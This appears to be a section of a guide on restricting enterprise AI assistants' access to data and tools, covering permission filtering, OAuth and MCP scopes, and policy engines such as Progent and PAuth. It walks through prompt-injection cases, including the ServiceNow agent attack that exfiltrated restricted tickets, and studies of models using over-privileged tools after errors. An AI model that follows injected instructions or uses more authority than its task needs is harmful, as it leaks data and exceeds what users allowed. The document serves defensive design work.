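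The system can filter passages by permission before or after the search. Suppose the analyst asks about pay and the system retrieves the 20 closest passages. If it filters after the search, it may remove 18 of them because they come from human resources files she cannot open. The model then has to answer from the other two, even though useful passages she could open may rank just below the top 20. If the system filters first, it searches only what she may open and can return a full 20. This can slow the search, but it is the safer default because restricted passages never enter the results, where a programming error or a careless log could expose them. Filtering after the model has written its answer is too late, because the model has already used the restricted text.

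Whichever order the designer picks, the copied permissions can be out of date. Suppose the index refreshes at 2 a.m. and the firm removes a contractor from the payroll team at 9 a.m. If the index lists individuals by name, he can get payroll passages from the assistant for another 17 hours, even though he can no longer open the files themselves. If the index lists groups and checks membership with each question, his removal takes effect at once. A change to a folder's own access list still has to wait for the refresh, and one such change can affect thousands of passages. Similarly, restricting access to 31,000 overshared files does not reduce the assistant's reach until the index refreshes.

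Stale permissions can also prevent someone who has just been given access to a file from finding it. This doesn't leak data, but an administrator may respond by granting the person wider access than they need.

A designer can catch most outdated permissions by checking in the source system that the user can still open each document, just before its passages enter the model's context. For 20 passages, this takes at most 20 quick checks. The firm can test this by removing a dummy account from a group and timing how long the assistant keeps answering that account from the group's files.

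None of this corrects an access list that already lets people see too much. It also doesn't settle whether permission to see each source includes permission to see an answer that combines them, a question the NCCoE raises in its concept paper. For instance, someone with access to separate team budgets might be able to work out a redundancy plan that nobody has shown her.

### Fixed rules or a model as the filter

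Fixed filters need a record of who may see what. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried having a language model read a written description of the user's role and decide what that user may see. An administrator could then change a role by rewriting the description, without relabelling documents or retraining a classifier.

In ARBITER, a model checks the question against the user's role, and the system adds the role to the search so that suitable documents rank higher. The model drafts an answer, separate software checks that the retrieved text supports it, and the model then checks the draft against the role again. Lorenzo and colleagues tested this on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each character class may use only certain spells. The correct response was to refuse 261 of the 389 test questions and answer the other 128.

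The best of the four small models they tried reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct (87%), with recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system refused (91%). With the same mix of questions, 1,000 decisions would include about 671 that call for refusal. ARBITER would catch 91% of these, or 611, and let 60 through. Since 611 is 87% of all its refusals, it would refuse about 702 questions in total, 91 of them wrongly. The same calculation for the fixed filter, which compared the user's role with each spell's class labels, gives far fewer leaks:

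| Errors per 1,000 decisions | ARBITER | Fixed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions answered | 60 | 13 |
| Permitted questions refused | 91 | 81 |
| Total | 151 | 94 |

The fixed filter would probably do even better on company files. Lorenzo and colleagues explain that some of its errors arose because the model answered from its training, which had covered the game's public rules. A model would not have learned a firm's salaries that way. Other errors occurred because the search failed to retrieve the right document.

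In a real firm, most questions are legitimate. If only 50 of 1,000 questions called for refusal and ARBITER kept the same error rates, it would answer four or five of those 50 and wrongly refuse about 263 of the other 950. Staff would probably demand that the firm switch it off.

A persistent attacker would succeed more often than the 9% miss rate suggests, and injected text could mislead the filtering model too. A larger model might make fewer mistakes, but Lorenzo and colleagues say the system does not yet perform well enough to deploy. For now, a model is more useful as an extra check behind a fixed filter, for example on a long document that mixes open and restricted passages under a single access list.

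### When several people will see the output

Employees often use an assistant to write something for somebody else, so the readers' permissions can matter as well as those of the user and the assistant. *Position*, a paper from Microsoft (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), argues that everyone who will see an output must have permission to see all its sources.

Several attack scenarios support the argument. In one, a company fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on internal documents that include confidential pay policies. An employee outside human resources cannot open those policies, but he can learn their substance by questioning the model, perhaps without meaning to. Permission-aware retrieval doesn't help, because the information is now in the model itself. Software that scans answers for sensitive data can't detect whether an answer came from a document this employee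 isn't allowed to read.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an email scenario in which an outsider, Bob, sends Alice a message containing a hidden instruction. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it retrieves a confidential figure from her mailbox and includes it in disguised form. Alice reads the draft, notices nothing odd and sends it. In another scenario, text that Bob adds to a shared document causes Alice's assistant to insert material from her private files, which Bob then reads in the document. In both cases the assistant stays within Alice's permissions, and the data leaks through an output she meant Bob to have.

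Under their rule for fine-tuning, a user may use a model only if she can open every document used to train it. For retrieval, the system must check the permissions of the sender, every recipient and anyone copied in before it gives a document to the model. If any of them lacks access, the system either asks the user for explicit consent or leaves the document out. Alice learns from such a request that her reply to Bob would draw on a confidential file. If she were only asked to approve the draft, she could not have known this from reading it.

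The rule prevents these leaks even if nobody detects the injection. Bob's instruction may still mislead the model, but the model can't give him anything he couldn't already open.

Fine-tuning involves a trade-off between how many people can use a model and how much it can learn. Bhatt and colleagues draw a diagram with documents on one side, people or groups on the other, and lines linking each document to those who may open it. For a model to be safe, everyone who can use it must have a line to every document it was trained on. A set of people and documents linked in this way is called a biclique. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. As a shortcut, the researchers treat each distinct access list as a candidate group, collect every document that the whole group can open, and add anyone else who can open all of them. They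 then pick the candidate with the most lines.

Suppose all 600 staff can open the same 2,000 documents, and 20 people in finance can also open 70,000 more. A model for everyone has 600 × 2,000 = 1.2 million lines, and a model for finance has 20 × 72,000 = 1.44 million. The method would choose the finance model and leave 580 people without one. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users or documents as a future improvement. An administrator can also name the group first, and the system then selects only documents that everyone in the group can open. Microsoft uses a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a customer's own data, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument.

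For retrieval, the drawback mostly affects work with outsiders. A customer cannot open any of the firm's internal files, so the assistant would need somebody's consent to use even the refund policy in drafting a reply to her. The firm could reduce the need for consent by marking some documents as suitable for customers. When an outsider takes part, the system must also fall back on a general-purpose model that has not been trained on company data.

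The rule is also harder to apply when someone becomes a participant partway through a task. When the analyst asks her question about late deliveries, she is the only participant, so the assistant may retrieve anything that she can open. The customer becomes a participant only when the injected instruction makes the model write a reply. For the rule to work, the system has to check whether the customer may see everything already in the model's context before it sends anything. The rule also relies on accurate access lists, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

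### The ServiceNow case

In 2025, the security company AppOmni reported an attack in which delegated access worked much as its designers intended. ServiceNow sells software for running IT help desks and other business processes, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, made two of these agents available to an administrator. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

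Costello then created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but couldn't read other people's. From that account he filed a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. When the administrator had the summarising agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and passed part of the work to the record-keeping agent. That agent opened a ticket the ordinary user was not allowed to see and copied its contents into the ticket Costello had filed, where the ordinary user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

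TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. But according to AppOmni, the agents run by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction. Both agents therefore already had the administrator's permissions, and the record-keeping agent added the tools to use them.

AppOmni criticises ServiceNow's default settings, which put agents published to the same channel in one team and let them find each other, often without the firm realising it. Costello called the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team agreed that the system worked as intended and updated the documentation to make this clearer.

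The two companies largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether customers should have to know them. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its criticism is fair, because clearer documentation helps only the administrators who read it. AppOmni's recommendations include putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, so that a summarising agent cannot call on one that edits records.

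Narrower permissions would also have helped. A token limited to the ticket being summarised would have prevented the assistant from reading another one. Participant-aware access control would also have stopped the copying, because the ordinary user could read the destination but not the source. Most firms have neither control, but an administrator can summarise tickets from an everyday account and keep the administrator account for administration. An injection might still copy a ticket that the everyday account can read, but it could not make anyone an administrator.

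## Limiting connectors and tools

File permissions and identities limit what an assistant can reach. Within those limits, an administrator chooses which services to connect and what each connection lets the assistant do.

### How a connector gets its access

Most connectors to online services get their access through OAuth. For example, when the analyst connects the assistant to the ticket system, the assistant's software sends her browser to the ticket system's own sign-in page, so the assistant never receives her password. The page lists the scopes the assistant requests, which are named permissions such as reading tickets. If she agrees, the sign-in service returns a one-time code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token that carries those scopes.

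She consents once, and the access can last for months. An access token often expires within an hour or so, but the sign-in service may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without her having to approve it again. A connector she approved in March for one project could still be reading tickets in October.

To end the access, she or an administrator has to revoke it. The sign-in service then stops issuing tokens, although a token already in use may keep working until it expires. Revoking access also doesn't delete anything the connector has already copied elsewhere.

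If staff can approve connectors themselves, any of the firm's 600 employees can open a new route into its data by clicking a button. It is safer for an administrator to approve each connector first. In a 2026 paper on connectors from other AI companies, Microsoft says its own Copilot connectors combine central administrator consent with narrow permissions and rapid revocation, and that administrators can see who accessed which data.

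### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many developers build connectors using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for joining assistants to other systems. *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 revision, makes authorisation optional, so a buyer can't assume that an MCP connector checks who is calling it. The specification covers connectors that work over the web. Those that run on the user's own machine should instead get their credentials from their local environment, for example from a key stored on that machine.

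For connectors that support authorisation, the strictest rules concern tokens. The assistant's software must state which connector it wants a token for. The connector must reject any token issued for a different connector and must not pass it on. An attacker who takes over the calendar connector therefore can't use the tokens it receives to open the mailbox. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements, this protection depends on the sign-in service supporting it.

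The rules on scopes are weaker. A connector should specify which scopes a request needs, and the assistant's software should ask for only those. If the connector doesn't specify any, the software asks for every scope that the connector lists as supported. Under the specification, that list is meant to be a bare minimum, but a careless developer may include every scope, and the analyst would then see a consent page listing them all.

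Scopes also tend to accumulate. When the assistant tries something its token doesn't cover, the connector refuses and names the missing scope. The software can then request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. If the assistant gets permission to write so that it can answer one ticket, it may still have that permission when it summarises the next fifty. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the authority agents keep after using it, treats checking each call and limiting access over its lifetime as separate properties. Each of the fifty reads could pass a check while an injection could still exploit the leftover permission to write.

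A firm can take some of these decisions away from individual users. Sage IT, a technology vendor, describes an MCP option called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an organisation grant access centrally through its own identity provider.

### When company data goes to another vendor

The firm should consider whether to make the connection at all before it narrows any permission scopes. A connector to another company's assistant sends data outside the systems that the firm's administrators control.

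Microsoft distinguishes between synced and federated connectors. A synced connector copies files into another vendor's store so that searches run faster. The copies keep the permissions from the last sync, so they can go out of date. A federated connector fetches files when the user makes a request, and Microsoft checks the user's permissions each time. Both types give the other vendor the files' text and details such as file names.

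In May 2026, Microsoft asked its own assistant and the business versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to summarise a SharePoint file under various settings.

| Setting | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no permission to open the file | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Data-loss rule stops Copilot processing the labelled file | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
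| Label encrypts the file, but the user may open it | Read it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it |
| Restricted Access Control, user outside the group | No access | No access | No access | Gave a summary from search metadata |
| Hidden site, file not recently used | Did not find it | Did not find it | Did not find it | Did not find it |

Microsoft sells Copilot, and its paper recommends Copilot connectors over the alternatives. The paper includes no reply from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the test used a single simple request. The result in the second row is less serious than it looks, because administrators had configured the rule to block Copilot, not ChatGPT. But a firm that wrote such a rule to protect its board papers needs to know that connecting ChatGPT could make the rule ineffective.

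Ordinary file permissions worked in all four products, which is another reason to correct those permissions before relying on labels. Hiding a site also worked better than expected, at least for files the user hadn't used recently. The Claude result under Restricted Access Control is more worrying, because a summary drawn from search metadata could still reveal what a payroll file is about. In a related test, Claude decrypted a preview of an encrypted file. Microsoft warns that products may have changed since May, so a firm should repeat these tests with dummy files before it connects anything.

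Microsoft also recommends that vendors let customers choose which sites a connector can reach and whether it may store content externally. An organisation could usefully ask any vendor, including Microsoft, whether its connectors offer these choices.

### What a scope cannot express

A firm that connects a service has to work with the scopes the service offers, which are often broader than the task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Slack, the workplace chat service, where permission to send a message typically covers anyone in the workspace. A firm that grants this permission so that its assistant can post summaries in the support channel also lets it write to the chief executive. The scope permits a kind of operation and can't be used to specify which message should go to which person.

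Scopes are this coarse because people have to read consent pages, and few would read one with a separate entry for every possible recipient. By Zhu and colleagues' count, Gmail offers software 79 operations but only 10 scopes. Slack has 247 operations and 84 scopes, which allows finer choices but makes the list longer.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes least privilege at several levels. An administrator can limit which tools the model sees, whether the current step may use them, the details of a call (such as the recipient or the amount), the data that comes back, and the authority one agent gives another. Scopes do little about any of these except the first. Systems such as Progent and PAuth aim to set finer limits by checking tool calls against written rules or the user's task.

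### Whether a single smallest set exists

Advice to grant "the minimum permissions" assumes that there is only one minimum. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption against the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations. Microsoft's contain 22,305 entries, across three ways of granting access, for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data.

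Xu counted one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the larger set allowed everything the smaller one did and more. He then grouped related operations into tasks and used a program to find every set of permissions that was sufficient for each task and contained no smaller sufficient set. Some tasks had two or more such sets, each allowing something that the other did not, so there was no single smallest set.

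| Permission table | Tasks | Tasks without a single smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, acting under the software's own identity | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Software can read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. The first allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something, and the second allows 565, of which 61 change something. A firm worried about theft might prefer the first because it gives access to less, while a firm worried about tampering would probably prefer the second because fewer of its operations change anything.

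Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4 for privilege, but the scale is often too coarse to show which of two permissions gives less access. For example, either of two permissions is enough to manage certain access grants, and both are rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that software can call) and the other reaches 11. For software acting for a work user, 67% of pairs of permissions that suffice for the same task had the same rating. So did 61% of the pairs in which one permission reached fewer endpoints.

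Xu generated the tasks from the tables' structure, not from records of what assistants do, so a firm may meet such choices more or less often than these rates suggest. His advice to show the alternatives to whoever approves the connector still seems right, because that person knows whether the firm is more worried about leaks or about damage.

Xu also asked six leading AI models to choose from lists that mixed the smallest sufficient sets with larger ones. The models picked one of the smallest sets in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of his measures of risk and better on at least one. Leaving the choice to a model is therefore better than requesting everything, but worse than having someone look at the list.

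### How MiniScope computes a small set

Choosing scopes by hand becomes tedious when a task uses several services. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to automate this. It uses each service's documentation to identify which operations each scope allows, and weights each scope by the number of those operations. It then finds the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the assistant's plan.

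Suppose the plan uses three tools, which search tickets, read a ticket and look up the customer's contact details. The service offers four scopes:

| Scope | Cost | Search tickets | Read a ticket | Look up contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ticket index | 4 | yes | no | no |
| B: ticket reading | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| C: contact reading | 6 | no | no | yes |
| D: full support access | 40 | yes | yes | yes |

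Let each letter equal 1 if MiniScope requests that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to minimise

4A + 10B + 6C + 40D

while making sure that at least one chosen scope covers each tool:

- Search: A + B + D ≥ 1
- Read: B + D ≥ 1
- Contact: C + D ≥ 1

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The answer is B and C, which total 16. Picking the narrowest scope for each tool separately would give A, B and C, which total 20, even though B already covers searching. The better choice is easy to see with four scopes, but harder to see with Slack's 84.

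When a plan needs a scope the assistant doesn't have, MiniScope asks the user to grant it. Separate software then checks every call and keeps the real credentials away from the model. If instructions injected into a ticket lead the assistant to attempt a deletion, the software stops the call unless someone has granted a scope that allows deleting. It will not stop an injection that uses a granted scope for the wrong purpose, such as reading a different customer's ticket.

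Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to task time. When language models chose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

They also examined the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested, and found six connectors whose scopes were too broad. ChatGPT's Gmail scopes allowed 50 operations, though the tools it offered needed only 32. The scopes let it change and delete mail, although it advertised only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, which it didn't advertise either. Both companies may have corrected this since December 2025, but an administrator can check by comparing the consent page with the list of advertised tools.

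Zhu and colleagues tested permissions, speed and the burden on users, but did not report how often injection attacks succeed. The cost rule is rather crude because it counts deleting a mailbox the same as reading one message. In the BigQuery example, it would choose the permission with 286 operations, even though that one allows more than twice as many changes. Zhu and colleagues say a developer can substitute another rule, and a firm worried about tampering should weight changes more heavily.

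### Models that reach for the stronger tool

An assistant may have several tools that could do the same job. Telling the model to prefer the least powerful one is easier than removing the others, so it matters whether models comply.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, any one of which could complete the task. Three tools had ordinary privileges and three had more than the task needed. In one task, a user asks to enrol a student on a course, and the model can either submit an ordinary enrolment or use an administrator's tool that skips the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable, but a second call would have worked.

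Yang and colleagues counted how often models used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 tasks, but used one in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed.

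Standard safety training didn't fix this. A method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests cut one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5%, but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on worked examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. An instruction to use the least powerful tool also helped, but its effect weakened as the number of errors grew.

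In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the tasks on eight models. They tested the same instruction alone, a label on each tool stating how powerful it was, and the two together. The combination looked excellent by Yang and colleagues' measure, on which Kimi K2.5, a large open model, fell from 18.0% to 1.7%.

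However, that measure ignores a model that tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a stronger one. Since a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have succeeded, the stronger tool was still unnecessary. Counting every use of a stronger tool gives a much less comfortable picture:

| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
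| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The drawback of Claude's low rates was that it completed only 19.9% of tasks without guidance, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the errors. Stopping may be the right thing to do in an office, though users would find it annoying.

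These results favour removing unneeded tools over telling the model to avoid them, though only indirectly, because neither team tested removal. In every task the ordinary tools were enough, so removing the stronger ones would have prevented their use and still left the model a way to finish. Parkinson and colleagues also conclude that labels and instructions should supplement enforcement, not replace it. Neither team planted injections, so the models chose excessive tools without an attacker's influence. An attacker who wanted a particular tool used could presumably inject instructions to use it.

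Taking a tool off the model's list may not be enough alone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) warns that common agent frameworks, by default, treat showing a tool to a model as authorising its use. The firm should therefore also remove the matching scope from the token, so that the service refuses any call that is still made.

### Trimming the scopes for ticket summaries

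Suppose the invented firm wants its assistant to summarise support tickets about late deliveries. It considers its options in order, starting with the one that removes the most access.

The firm first decides which services to connect. Summarising a ticket requires the ticket system but not mail or files, so the firm disconnects both. It then drops the scopes for changing and deleting tickets, because the assistant only has to read them.

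The firm then limits which records the assistant can see. The ticket system has no scope for a single queue, so the firm gives the assistant its own account that can open only the late-delivery queue. Of the firm's 600 staff, only the 40 in customer support can use it. Finally, the firm sets tokens to expire after an hour and turns off refresh tokens, so support staff must sign in again if they need a summary after that.

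| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket scopes | `tickets.read`, `tickets.write`, `tickets.delete` | `tickets.read` |
| Mail scopes | `mail.read`, `mail.send` | none |
| File scopes | `files.read`, `files.write` | none |
| Records | Every ticket the user can open | Late-delivery queue |
| Users | 600 | 40 |
| Duration | Until somebody revokes it | One hour |

The model may still try to follow the hidden instruction about the salary spreadsheet in the customer's ticket, but the assistant has no token for the file store and can't write a reply. The injection can still distort the summary. It could also make the assistant add other customers' details from tickets in the queue, which a hurried employee might then paste into an email.

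These limits also make the assistant less useful. Support staff have to send their own replies, and the analyst can't use this assistant for her original question, because she also wanted to know what colleagues had promised by email. Somebody will eventually ask for mail to be reconnected. The firm should route such requests to an administrator, because otherwise a busy employee can restore `tickets.write` with one click the next time a "missing scope" message appears.

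## Checking each action against the user's task

After the cuts described above, the firm's assistant can only read tickets in the late-delivery queue. Suppose support staff now want it to save each summary as an internal note on the ticket, so that the next colleague doesn't have to read the whole exchange. Saving a note requires `tickets.write`, a scope that also lets the assistant reply to customers and change any ticket it can open. The ticket system offers no narrower scope.

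The firm can instead put a policy engine between the model and the tools. This is ordinary software that checks each call against fixed rules, based on the tool, the resource it would affect and the other arguments (details the model fills in, such as a recipient or an amount). It then allows the call, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The model proposes calls but has no part in the decision, so text that misleads it doesn't change the rules.

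### A policy for the ticket summary

A member of the support team opens ticket 4417 and asks for a summary. The assistant's software takes the ticket number from her screen and loads four rules:

```
allow   read_ticket   when ticket = 4417
allow   add_note      when ticket = 4417 and audience = "internal"
ask     add_note      when ticket = 4417 and audience = "customer"
refuse  everything else
```

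The model first proposes `read_ticket(ticket = 4417)`. The call matches the first rule, so the engine passes it to the connector and the ticket's text enters the model's context.

The text contains an injection that directs the assistant to copy another customer's ticket into a note this customer can read. The model complies and proposes `read_ticket(ticket = 4390)`. The access token would permit this, because ticket 4390 is in the same queue. But the call matches only the last rule, so the engine refuses it and returns an error message. The model can still write the summary of ticket 4417 and save it as an internal note.

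The injection compromised the model, but the engine blocked the resulting action. This worked partly because the rules used the ticket number from the screen. If the model had supplied the number, the injection could have changed it. The engine also refuses anything the rules don't mention, so nobody at the firm had to foresee this particular attack.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a policy engine with rules much like these. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a pattern, such as any email address at the firm's own domain. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, it then tells the model why the call failed so that the model can try another way, but it can instead stop the assistant or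 consult the user.

Some of Progent's policies are hand-written and stay the same for every task. An organisation could use one to forbid payments to accounts outside an approved list. Progent checks these "generic" policies first. If they neither allow nor forbid a tool call, it applies a policy for the current task, which a language model writes from the user's request and the list of available tools. The model writes this policy before the assistant has retrieved anything, so no injection can influence the initial version.

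However, a user's request may not specify everything the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the jobs listed in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the assistant needs three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would need one more. Both the legitimate and the malicious instructions reach the assistant as text in an email.

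Progent updates the policy as follows:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the user's request and the call, but not the text that the call returned.
2. If a change might be needed, a model reads the returned text and drafts a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by fixed procedures, checks whether the draft would allow any call that the current policy blocks.
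4. If it would not, Progent adopts the draft automatically. If it would, Progent requires approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a new policy P′ without approval only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals. In the example, a rule that restricts Slack messages to the user's own account takes effect immediately, while the three extra tools need approval. Email forwarding would also need approval if the injection caused the model that drafts the policy to allow it. The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one, so whoever approves the expansion must make that judgement. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

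Shi and colleagues ran those tests with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the policy writer:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial generated policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates on, a careful person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Nearly all the protection came from the initial policy, which is encouraging because the model wrote it before reading any untrusted content. The 1.0% comes from a fairly demanding test, in which the user approves everything. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the policy updates, again with automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only marginally. The 0% deserves less weight because it depends on a reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and who recognises an attacker's address when an update would add it.

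One AgentDojo test counts an attack as successful if the model merely attempts a certain call. Shi and colleagues had to correct those results by hand, because Progent blocks the call without stopping the model from attempting it.

The tests also support checking the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence in which a model chooses the tools for each task in advance but sets no limits on how the assistant uses them. That defence blocked more useful work and let more attacks through than Progent did. If a task involves sending one message, the defence must either remove the messaging tool or let the assistant send messages to anyone.

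Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant. It cut the success rate of attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues think a person would struggle to tell them apart too.

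A firm that buys its assistant from a vendor can route the assistant's tool calls through Progent without changing the product. This setup doesn't cover tools built into the product, so the firm would have to ask the vendor which calls bypass Progent.

### PAuth

A rule can be correct and still allow more than the user's task requires. If a firm caps payments at $500 and a user asks the assistant to pay $100, the cap would also permit a payment of $499. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, use this example to argue for authorising the exact operation that a task implies. They assume that an attacker may control the assistant completely, so in their system, PAuth, each service checks incoming calls itself.

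Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. PAuth would handle the request in these steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. This model sees the task and the descriptions of the tools but no mail or web pages, so an injection in those can't reach it.
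3. Ordinary software works out from the program which call the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this specification a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records where the number came from. The assistant can pass the envelope on but can't alter it undetected.
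5. Chase checks the signature, does the division and accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi account. If the assistant tries to send $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

No scope could express this limit in advance, because the amount isn't known until Citi reports the balance. Progent's current version writes a policy for each task, so Sharma and colleagues understate what it can do when they class it among systems that enforce rules written before the task. But Progent has no equivalent of the signed envelope, and it relies on a model to turn what the assistant has read into new limits.

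Sharma and colleagues report that PAuth allowed all 100 benign tasks in their benchmark and asked the user about all 634 adversarial calls, which they count as blocking them. They based most of the benchmark on AgentDojo and added five shopping tasks that involve both a shop and a bank.

Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real requests, PAuth's perfect score on them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with it interrupting up to about 3% of legitimate tasks. The same calculation for the 634 calls would give an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share it lets through if they were a random sample of attacks, but they are not. Nearly half of them, 304, belong to 25 travel and shopping tasks. Sharma and colleagues constructed the calls by changing an important detail, using a tool the task didn't need or skipping a condition. PAuth checks exactly these things, so the result shows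 that the software works as designed but is little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who looks for a way around it.

The perfect score for benign tasks also depends on how the researchers worded them. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth admitted only 71 of the 100 without asking the user. In one original task, the assistant must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using details in a message from Bob. The reworded task includes her name, email address and the two channels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks favour PAuth because they are mostly unambiguous and self-contained.

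They suggest that an assistant could fill in such details before submitting the task and highlight them for the user to confirm. To do this, the assistant must read Bob's message, which may be untrusted. If an injection in the message changes the email address and the user confirms it, PAuth will enforce the wrong address. One of PAuth's stated assumptions is that the user carefully reviews every task, and none of the 634 calls tested this stage.

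PAuth therefore seems best suited to payments, bookings and other tasks that a user can specify exactly. It would probably work badly for the analyst's question about late deliveries, because the assistant has to judge which emails are relevant. When a value depends on a model's judgement, PAuth puts in a placeholder that no real value can match, so every call that uses such a value would go back to her for approval. Each service also has to install PAuth, or the organisation has to run a trusted proxy in front of it.

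### Checking where a request came from and what happened before it

The firm's four rules judge each call separately. Three systems published in 2026 also consider the events that led up to it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) adapts mandatory access control, a method from operating systems in which central rules override the choices of individual users and programs. Its framework, SEAgent, labels each tool by how sensitive its action is and whether outsiders could have written what it returns. It also labels agents and document stores, and its rules govern the paths between all of these. One rule blocks a sensitive change if unfiltered outside content came earlier on the path.

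With four such rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% to 0%. SEAgent also tracks requests from one agent to another, so with suitable labels it would probably have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which a summarising agent passed work to one that edited records. Unlike Progent, it allows any action that no rule forbids, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let an attack through.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a record of what the assistant has already done in the session. Its engine blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential files and sending external mail. It can also catch longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy.

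To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into the assistant's run instead of waiting for a model to fall for an injection. Depending on the attack, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of AgentDojo cases without the engine and in none with it. He also compared his engine with an older version of Progent that used hand-written policies. Both had a 0% attack success rate in every setting he could compare and completed similar amounts of useful work. The session record therefore gave no measurable advantage over well-written rules for single calls, at least on AgentDojo. An attacker can also evade it by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, as he acknowledges.

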